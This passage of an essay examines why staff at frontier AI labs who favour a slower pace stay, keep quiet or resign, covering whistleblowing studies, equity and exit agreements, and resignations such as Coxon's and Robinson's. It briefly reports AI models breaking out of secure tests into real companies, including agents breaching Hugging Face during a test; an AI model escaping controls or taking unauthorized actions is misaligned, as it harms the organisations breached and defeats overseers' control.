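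Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers, most often through harassment or dismissal. Blowing the whistle harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. At least 87 percent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, though at least a third also had a grudge.

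The retaliation rate of about 60 percent can't be applied to everyone who reports a problem, because the sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers. Those lists leave out cases in which a manager quickly and quietly fixed the problem. They also leave out people who reported and got nowhere, and those who saw the same wrongdoing but said nothing. Beri and Baker acknowledge that without such cases they can't easily tell what makes people report or what makes a report succeed. Retaliation can make a case famous, which would inflate the rate, while people who stay anonymous may avoid both retaliation and fame. Only 13 percent of the sample sought anonymity. Even if the 30 people had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, the 60 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

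The cases are better evidence of what worries people who do come forward. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report, at least 43 percent had feared retaliation and at least 47 percent had worried about losing social standing. The business students described much the same worries, although they had far less at stake.

### What AI researchers said they would do

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI researchers directly about dissent. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. One question was what respondents would do if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

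Of all the researchers asked, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid doing it, most said they would complain to a superior or sign a petition, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing. Opposition to other military work was weaker. Only 6 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on military logistics, compared with 58 percent for lethal autonomous weapons.

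Respondents gave these answers in 2019 about a hypothetical case, and they risked nothing by answering. The meta-analysis of whistleblowing gives reason to expect that fewer people would act than said they would. Respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, where a company's decision would not have put their own jobs at risk. The survey combined resigning with threatening to resign, although resigning is a much greater sacrifice. Such a survey can help a lab estimate how many people might join a threatened walkout, but not how many would follow through.

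The answers also depend on how clearly wrong the work seems. Many researchers regard building a weapon that chooses its own targets as plainly wrong. Far fewer would say that about training the next model in January when they would have preferred June. Some who want the delay would still rather train the model than leave the lead to a competitor. The share who would resign over pace could therefore be much lower than 31 percent, though it could be higher among people who think the next model might kill everyone.

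### What carries over to a dispute about pace

Most of this research is about wrongdoing or routine improvements, and disagreements about a pause usually involve neither. An accountant who discovers fraud can show an investigator the books. But two honest researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether their lab should stop, because they differ about how dangerous the next model will be, what competitors will do and how much a few months of safety work would achieve. An investigator could not settle those questions before the lab has to decide.

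For *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Taggart and Bedwell interviewed staff at four US agencies that manage public lands about how employees respond to controversial policies. They classified the responses by how much effort people put in and whether they meant to help, to harm or neither. The responses include sabotage and neglect, but also "high engaged duty," in which people work hard at their jobs without trying to advance or undermine the policy. The older four-response model has no obvious place for these people. Frontier labs probably employ many of them, who think the pace is wrong but still do excellent work on the next model, and their managers could easily mistake them for supporters.

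In their research on silence, Morrison and Milliken advise managers to seek out bad news because an organization can't fix a problem its leaders don't know about. This advice is little help when the chief executive has heard the case for slowing down many times and rejects it. Staff who say nothing in that situation may have correctly judged, rather than merely assumed, that one more objection won't change the company's strategy.

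Several of the business students interviewed felt able to raise a problem with a particular project even though they couldn't criticize the organization as a whole. A researcher who thinks her lab is moving too fast may likewise find it easier to ask for a week to rerun a test than to argue for a slower schedule, and her manager is more likely to agree. But if she and her colleagues only ask for short delays, the people who set the schedule may never learn how many of them think it is too fast.

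## Why do staff who want a slower pace stay, and why do many stay quiet?

Brian Barry complained that calling people loyal doesn't explain why they stay. Some people who think AI is moving too fast have explained why they work at frontier labs. One of the fullest explanations comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In an essay about the move, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them, including Anthropic, try. He took the job because he thought it might be the best way he could help.

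### Would the replacement be worse?

The usual defense of staying is that a worried person does more good inside a lab than whoever would replace her. For this to be true, she must have real influence, her replacement must be less careful or less able, and her work must not speed up the lab enough to cancel out the good she does.

People who compare jobs often consider who would replace them in one job but forget to ask who would otherwise fill the other. Suppose a safety researcher at a lab does 10 units of good a year by making models safer and 4 units of harm by making them more useful, which speeds up the race. Her replacement would do 7 units of good and the same harm, so she adds 3 by staying. She could do 5 units of good at a nonprofit, but if its next choice would do 4, she would add only 1 by going there, so she should stay at the lab. If she forgot that the nonprofit would have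 hired someone else, she would compare 3 with 5 and wrongly conclude that she should leave.

A researcher who stays may excuse helping the lab move faster by saying that someone else would do the same work. But if she is that easy to replace, the lab has little reason to make concessions to keep her. If she is hard to replace, she has leverage, but she also speeds up the lab more than a replacement would. The argument for staying to influence the lab is more convincing for someone whose influence comes from the job itself, such as a person who decides whether a model has passed a safety test. She can delay a release even if many others could do her job.

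Critics also say that the company as a whole does harm, so nobody should work there. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He bases his decision on the effect of his own work, so he doesn't regard that question as decisive. This reasoning has a weakness when many employees use it, because each one assumes that the others will stay. Each of 1,000 employees may be right that her departure would barely affect the lab, but if all 1,000 left, the lab would have to stop.

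Carlsmith considers the view that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the labs, because the labs have strong reasons to resist restraint. He replies that a lab can promote restraint itself, by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation, and that many proposals for a pause are meant to allow time for safety research that somebody has to do. He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, which could make their thinking more uniform and make them less willing to criticize the company. He accepts that his working there adds to the problem.

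An employee may also leave her influence unused. Objecting can lose her goodwill, so she has a reason to save her objection for a more important decision, and a more powerful model is always on the way. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith does this in part, since he would treat being unable to write as much as he wants, on the subjects he wants, as a strong reason to go. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so, but he doesn't specify the conditions in the essay.

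### If we stop, someone less careful leads

Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that companies keep building partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reports. This argument compares a company with its rivals, not with a fixed standard of safety. In the earlier example, having the careful company ahead raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 80 percent, so the argument favors continuing. It would favor continuing just as strongly if the chance rose from 10 to 30 percent.

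The argument that the world is better off with a careful lab in front can justify almost any speed, as long as the lab's rival is worse. Suppose a careful lab tests each new model for twelve weeks and its rival for six. The rival cuts its testing to two weeks and starts to catch up, so the careful lab cuts its own to four. Its staff can still say that they test for twice as long as the rival and that the world is better off with them in front. Yet they are now testing for a third as long as before, on models that are probably more dangerous.

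The argument is weaker if the careful lab's models are about as hard to control as everyone else's. Marks pointed out that models "from multiple developers" had broken out of secure tests and into real companies, and Anthropic's were among those that took unauthorized actions. This should make staff less sure that it matters which lab leads, though it doesn't show that the labs are equally careful, since they may differ in how they respond.

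The argument is also weaker if the leading lab's progress helps its competitors catch up. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, argued that each round of training gives only a temporary advantage. Cheaper competitors such as the Chinese company Moonshot can close the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If he is right, a careful lab that releases a better model also speeds up the less careful labs it was trying to stay ahead of.

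A lead is only useful for safety if the company eventually gives some of it up by slowing down when the danger is greatest. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If a lab stayed ahead for years without giving up any of its lead, its staff would have good reason to doubt that it ever would.

The value of a pause depends largely on how others would respond. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an interview, speaking only for himself, how he would approach the decision. If a model might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could be sure, he would mainly consider what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on. No leading lab has tried a long unilateral pause, so staff on both sides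 can only guess how others would react.

Amodei favors what he calls a "Race to the Top," in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. He rejects the idea that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says they almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is Hirschman's exit at the hiring stage, where employers learn from the people they fail to recruit. But Amodei is judging his own strategy, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way.

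Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else would do it anyway, and that the remedy in principle is an enforceable agreement that nobody will try. So an employee who stays because of the race should welcome a coordinated pause if she can trust the inspections to enforce it. If she would oppose it even then, she has some other reason for continuing, such as the benefits of AI or her fear of a tyrannical enforcer.

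Even if a company is right to race, it doesn't follow that an employee who wants a slower pace should work there. She might do more good in a government agency, and she also needs the argument about her own influence to rule that out.

### Shares and stock listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though a typical employee probably has much less, because early staff tend to hold far more than recent hires.

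Whether shares keep someone in her job depends on whether they have vested, meaning she has worked long enough to own them outright. Under ordinary terms, the effects are as follows.

| Her shares | Does she lose them by leaving? | Do they discourage her from speaking? |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet vested | Yes | Yes, if criticism could get her fired |
| Vested, but she can't sell yet | No | Yes, if criticism could lower the price or the company decides who may sell |
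| Sold | No | No |

Unvested shares give staff a stronger financial reason to stay when a company does well. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $1 million that vest evenly over four years. If she left, she would give up $250,000 for each remaining year at the original share price, or $2.5 million if the price had risen tenfold.

A listing also eventually makes it easier to leave. Once staff can sell their vested shares, they can afford to go, and their threats to leave become more credible. Palazzolo raised this possibility on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* It is too soon to know whether many will leave. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that insiders still have billions of shares under lock-up, a temporary ban on selling after a listing. The price also fell from $111.50 at the opening on Wednesday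 to $88.30 by Friday's close, so the value of those shares when the ban ends is uncertain. If many employees leave then, outsiders will struggle to tell which of them are protesting and which have become rich enough to stop working.

Employees at private companies can sometimes sell shares before a listing, in sales that the company arranges. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). In a sale earlier that year, Anthropic staff sold less stock than investors had wanted to buy, perhaps because some staff expected a better price after the listing.

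Shares that people can't sell don't always keep them quiet. Ho left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 of shares, which he described as a huge proportion of his net worth and could not sell until after a listing and lock-up. He still publicly told his former colleagues that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised them to sell their shares if they could. But his warning was about the labs' finances, and he was starting a company to sell training data to the labs, which a critic of their safety would find harder to do.

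Shares may also affect what people believe. If a safety tester owns $40 million of stock and her report would delay a release and lower the share price by 5 percent, she would lose $2 million by reporting honestly. One reader raised this kind of conflict with Carlsmith, who replied that it was real but he would accept the shares for now, citing his family and the freedom to change careers as well as what he could donate. In his essay he says he will try to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value.

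In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that his shares influenced him much compared with his social circle, his stable high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

Staff can also stay for money they plan to give away. According to another employee in that discussion, Anthropic matches donations of shares, and relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half their equity. An early employee who gives away $10 million would direct $40 million to charity. If she plans to spend it on AI safety research, she could reasonably stay until more of her shares vest, even if she dislikes the company's pace.

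### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used the threat of canceling vested shares to keep former employees from criticizing it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that quotes parts of the exit agreement, traces lifelong promises not to criticize the company back to at least 2017. Employees who left in the early years had no shares to lose. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later acknowledged that the threat dated from 2019.

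The agreement also barred former employees from acknowledging that it existed, according to the first report on it, which Kelsey Piper published in Vox on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who broke it was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. Employees who didn't sign within 60 days of leaving could lose all their vested shares, which were often worth millions of dollars and which they had assumed were already theirs.

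OpenAI pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, it gave them seven days, and it told one person who asked for more time that not signing "could impact your equity." When another refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company told him he could not take part in future share sales. OpenAI was private and arranged those sales itself, so he might have held his shares for years without being able to sell them.

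*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in 2024 after losing trust in OpenAI's leadership, did not sign. He estimated that the shares he was giving up made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He wanted to remain free to criticize the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. He still couldn't speak entirely freely, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

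The day after Piper's report, Sam Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. A few days later, Vox published documents showing that he and other executives had signed the terms, as Gizmodo reported. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew, in a declaration reported by Fortune (2025). The court refused to accept the brief that Markov's declaration supported, so it never ruled on the accusation.

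On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting almost certainly changed this decision. Kwon said the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, yet it was still using the old terms at the end of April. It withdrew them within a week of the first report. The company also gave up much less by withdrawing them than it would by delaying a model.

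The release left some uncertainty. Some former employees received an email that freed them from the non-disparagement clause, while others learned only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One person who had been released had to ask for permission to say so, which he got, because he had also promised to keep the clause secret. Carlsmith mentions secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies at Anthropic too. OpenAI's share purchase in August 2026 did include former employees. A company has much less control over who sells once it is listed and the lock-up has ended, but OpenAI has not listed yet.

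The agreements probably kept few people at OpenAI, because many current employees didn't know about them. They mattered more after people left. In East Germany, departures showed those who remained how many others were unhappy. At OpenAI, a researcher could resign over safety and her colleagues might never hear why, so the company lost a critic and the others learned little from her departure.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

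Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's agreement and now works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, doesn't think non-disparagement clauses are the main deterrent to criticism. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that, as far as she could remember, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She gave more weight to ordinary confidentiality agreements, which already forbid criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. A non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism based on public information.

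Barnes also said that labs have informal power over critics. A lab can become less eager to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Someone who has already sold their shares and found another job may still keep quiet to protect those friends. Barnes added that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. This is one person's account, but it suggests that many critics would stay quiet even if labs dropped non-disparagement clauses.

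Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would get approval for public writing about his work there and could otherwise write freely, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still expected social pressure, confidential information and lack of time to limit what he wrote publicly. He was already a well-known writer on AI risk, and a new engineer might find it harder to get the same terms.

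Friends and a shared mission can keep people in a job they have doubts about, and can also change what they think. Carlsmith worried that a lab might be an echo chamber. He had published his main views before joining, so he and others can compare his later opinions with them. Without such a record, an employee who has stopped objecting may not know whether she found a good argument or just got used to her colleagues' views. Other people couldn't tell from her silence whether she had changed her mind or was afraid to speak.

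Some staff who stay do speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marks and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with much of what he said about the danger, and both kept working there.

People who leave to speak freely also lose access to information. Carlsmith was drawn to Anthropic partly by the chance to see how a frontier lab works, after years of writing about the subject from a distance. A researcher who resigns gives up that access, and her knowledge of the lab's models may be out of date within months. If she stays, she knows about the next model but can't tell the public.

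Barnes favors an arrangement that might help with this. A lab would mark certain public statements, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections or caveats to them. She thought it would especially suit promises to pause at a given level of capability, because staff are often the first to know whether the company is keeping its promise.

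## What have resignations over pace achieved?

A researcher who resigns from a frontier lab loses her say in its decisions and her access to its models. But she may be freer to speak, and her departure may worry colleagues, politicians or the public into acting. Such resignations date back to at least December 2020, when Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI over safety concerns and founded Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A later example is David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches. His essay about quitting came out on 3 October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

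### Who left, and what happened next

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) revisits the best-known departures. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks, which made his exit mainly a means of gaining a voice.

OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024. William Saunders left in February and at first declined to say why. He later explained his decision on a podcast, as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. Saunders had worked on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far smarter than people. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May. Leike had tried voice first, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities "for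 quite some time." OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but Leike described the team as "struggling for compute," according to Lawfare.

In October 2024, Miles Brundage left OpenAI, where he had led a team working on whether the company and the world were ready for AI that can do all the cognitive work people do (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company, quotes him and Daniel Kokotajlo on their reasons for leaving. Steven Adler's departure became public in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his warning about the race between labs.

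Two resignations in February 2026 count as safety-related exits but are poor evidence of dissent about pace. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" in his letter, which The American Bazaar quotes at length, but didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI could fully address that objection without delaying its next model.

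| Who left, and their job | When | Stated reason | Reported by | What the employer did in the following months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI | December 2020 | Safety concerns (paraphrase) | The Decoder | No known slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton, researcher, Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about risk (paraphrase) | Lichtenberg | No known slowdown |
| William Saunders, safety researcher, OpenAI | February 2024 | "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI" | Tangermann | No known slowdown |
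| Daniel Kokotajlo, researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | He had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership" | *OpenAI 2024-2025* | Dropped the exit terms he had refused to sign |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | May 2024 | Left amid disputes over the priority of safety (paraphrase) | Lichtenberg | Dissolved the Superalignment team |
| Jan Leike, head of alignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | Fortune | Dissolved the Superalignment team |
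| Miles Brundage, senior adviser, OpenAI | October 2024 | His research would be "more impactful externally" | *OpenAI 2024-2025* | Disbanded his team |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher, OpenAI | Public in January 2025 | Labs were taking a "risky gamble" | Fortune | No known slowdown |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" | The American Bazaar | Removed its pledge to pause about two weeks later |
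| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising built on an "archive of human candor" | Tech Brew | No known slowdown, which she hadn't asked for |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Nolan | Its chief executive called for slower progress four days later, then delayed a training run in November |
| David Robinson, safety transparency lead, OpenAI | October 2026 | "The time for trial and error is over" | Reuters | Replied that it already pauses when it needs to |

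Only two employers did anything that looks like a concession. OpenAI changed its exit terms, which had nothing to do with pace. Anthropic's delay was about pace, but Amodei has given other reasons for his change of mind, so Coxon's part in it is uncertain. OpenAI twice responded to the loss of a team's leaders by closing the team.

One reason for this poor record is that these people announced their resignations only after leaving, so the lab could no longer keep them by delaying a model. A resignation can still change a decision if it prompts others to act, such as colleagues who might also leave or a government that might intervene. Most of those who left AI labs visibly influenced few people, though Coxon's resignation reached far more.

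### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Nolan dates his post to a Monday, which would be 7 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* correctly say Tuesday. X gives each post a number based on when it went up, and Coxon's corresponds to 00:04 Universal Time on 9 September, which was just after 8 p.m. on Tuesday, 8 September, in New York.

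Coxon accused both companies of racing toward AI that could improve itself, but he criticized their staff for different reasons. He wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." In his account, Anthropic's staff had, but they carried on because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The charge against Anthropic is harder to answer, because better information might change the minds of people who don't understand a danger, but Coxon thought Anthropic's staff already understood it.

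The Next Web notes that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding by themselves whether to develop such powerful AI, a complaint that no single lab could resolve by delaying. He called on other staff to rethink what they were doing.

Coxon's Anthropic shares would have begun to vest in early November, shortly before the company listed, but he quit two months earlier, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the shares makes it hard to argue that he was exaggerating AI's power for financial gain, though it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

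Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with Coxon 83 minutes later, judging by the two posts' ID numbers, and gave his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Samuel Marks followed about six hours after Coxon, writing in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

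Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger, but not necessarily about their employer, and both kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best," which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that it was acting irresponsibly. If the three held similar views of the risk, as they appear to have, better evidence about it might not have settled their disagreement over whether to keep working there. They would also have needed to agree on how much good one person can do inside the company, and on whether a company that believes it is gambling with people's lives can be justified in continuing because a rival would be worse.

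Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. The numbers were less new than the reaction suggested. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only a decade, but it is still a personal judgment about something that has never happened. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and would rather debate AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

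### Why Coxon was heard

By 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Leike's resignation post in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's post had roughly 25 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was far more senior and made a similar accusation. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw Coxon's post than its view count suggests.

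The summer's incidents are an obvious explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in June the White House had forced two Anthropic models offline on national security grounds, as The Next Web reports. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the events of 2026 had dried the ground out. He also mentions AI's mathematical breakthroughs, which probably made talk of superhuman machines sound more plausible. By contrast, many people had seen Leike's resignation as a quarrel inside one company.

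Public anger about data centers may have helped too. Lichtenberg cites polls showing that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. People who are angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to believe the worst about AI companies, even though those bills have no bearing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

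Neither explanation is sufficient, because *Pacing the Frontier* had come out only a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, while the breach was still news, and had far more support from inside the labs than Coxon did. Its signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. But it asked only for tools, whereas Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message was much easier to repeat, and he had just given up his job.

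Endorsement from inside Anthropic probably mattered too. Readers who doubted Coxon because they had never heard of him could see that Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him. Hubinger replied so early that his reply could have helped the post spread. As far as is known, no senior colleagues who were staying gave Leike's resignation a comparable public endorsement. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit drew attention to the danger, and the voices of loyal colleagues made his account of it more credible.

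Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and Lambert suspects, without proof, that Coxon had asked AI safety groups to amplify the post. An interview with Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's popular podcast came out the same day. Planning can explain a post's strong start, but probably not 150 million views, and Lambert thinks nobody involved expected anything close to that number.

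Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start by chance and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is weak evidence that Coxon was right. I can't test a ranking of these causes on one case, but the comparison with the July letter suggests that a plain accusation mattered at least as much as good timing, and that is my best guess.

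Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell," and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders also responded, but he was already pressing for a pause before Coxon resigned, so his reaction is weaker evidence of influence. None of these statements slowed a training run. Fortune complained that the post left people anxious and unsure what to do next. Frightened readers had no specific decision to press their representatives on, such as whether to require inspections before a lab trains a larger model.

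### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, made a more specific complaint. In *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, his essay in The Atlantic, he agreed with earlier leavers that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough." But he thought the problem lay deeper than any particular rule or missing law, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. His view carries some weight because he had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

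He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and more safety research before companies develop stronger systems.

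Suppose, for example, that each of 12 launches has a 10 percent chance of a serious unforeseen failure. The chance of at least one is then about 72 percent. If the worst that can happen is that a chatbot gives some users bad advice, the company can apologize, fix the problem and make the next model safer. If the model can break into hospitals or power grids, the company may still learn from a failure, but other people suffer the harm. Trial and error is a much worse way to learn in the second case, even though the failure rate is the same.

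OpenAI's defense, made in a 2025 post on safety, is that progress is gradual, so each release prepares it for a slightly more capable successor. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage, by then an outside critic, objected that the post leaned toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Robinson's objection still applies if each model is only a little stronger than the last, because some model in the series will be the first whose failure nobody can easily repair, and the company may not know which one it is.

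The Hugging Face breach that Robinson cited supports part of his case. It happened during a test, so holding back a public release would not have prevented it. His demand for more safety research before development begins would at least apply early enough. The breach also poses a problem for people who want labs to learn from misbehaving models in controlled conditions, because the controls failed.

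OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down." Robinson's complaint was partly about who decides when that is. He described a company sprinting from one launch to the next, and such a company may set the threshold for slowing down too high. But his diagnosis is hard to act on and even harder to check. It is easier for an outsider to see whether a lab has delayed a model by six weeks than whether its culture has become more careful, even if its chief executive sincerely says it has.

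Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would usefully show what someone stood to gain or lose by speaking, but it can't settle whether trial and error is safe. A former employee who still holds shares loses money if his criticism lowers the company's value, and one who has sold them may finally be financially secure enough to speak honestly.

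Robinson's essay appeared a day after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but there is no evidence that their dismissal caused him to leave.

### What the labs lost

The clearest harm from the resignations is the loss of people who understood the danger. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such AI and wasn't ready for it. If so, the company had lost almost half of the people best placed to argue for a delay. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks. Kokotajlo was a critic and could not speak for everyone who left, but the drop in staff is consistent with Hirschman's fear that those who care most leave first.

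Departures sometimes led to more departures. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, cited changes in the culture since important colleagues had left when she quit. Someone who had stayed to work with Leike and Brundage would have had less reason to stay once both were gone. Her colleagues' exits had shown her that others were unhappy, as emigration did in East Germany, but she responded by leaving too.

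Teams can also lose their claim on resources. The Superalignment team lost its promised share of computing power when OpenAI dissolved the team. Its successor, Mission Alignment, lasted sixteen months before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025*. Joshua Achiam, who led it, became "chief futurist" and left in July. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left the same month, and Gizmodo joked about the turnover among the company's safety leaders.

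The people who resigned do not deserve all the blame for this. Leike said his team was short of computing power while he was still there, so staying had not secured what OpenAI had promised. Someone with little influence loses less of it by resigning. OpenAI also chose to close the teams when it could have appointed new leaders.

The loss is larger when the person leaving has a formal vote. Suppose a committee votes four to three to recommend delaying a release. If one of the four resigns and her replacement prefers to go ahead, the next such recommendation fails four to three. Company leaders can overrule an advisory committee, but they may find it awkward to do so. Most of those who left had no such vote. Sutskever had a more powerful one on OpenAI's board, but he lost that seat after Altman's return in November 2023, six months before he resigned.

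Altman explained the departures to The New Yorker by saying that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, The Decoder reports. Leike had said publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. If Altman regards that criticism as a difference in temperament, then even Leike's detailed explanation for leaving did not persuade him that OpenAI should change its priorities.

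### When leavers found rival labs

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI over safety concerns and started a company that has become OpenAI's biggest competitor. This is the most consequential exit over safety so far, and it may have sped up the race. A lab with no close rival can delay a model for six months and still be ahead, but if another lab is nearly level, it could lose customers, investors and researchers by waiting that long. Both labs then have a reason to hurry, even if the people running them would prefer to go slower.

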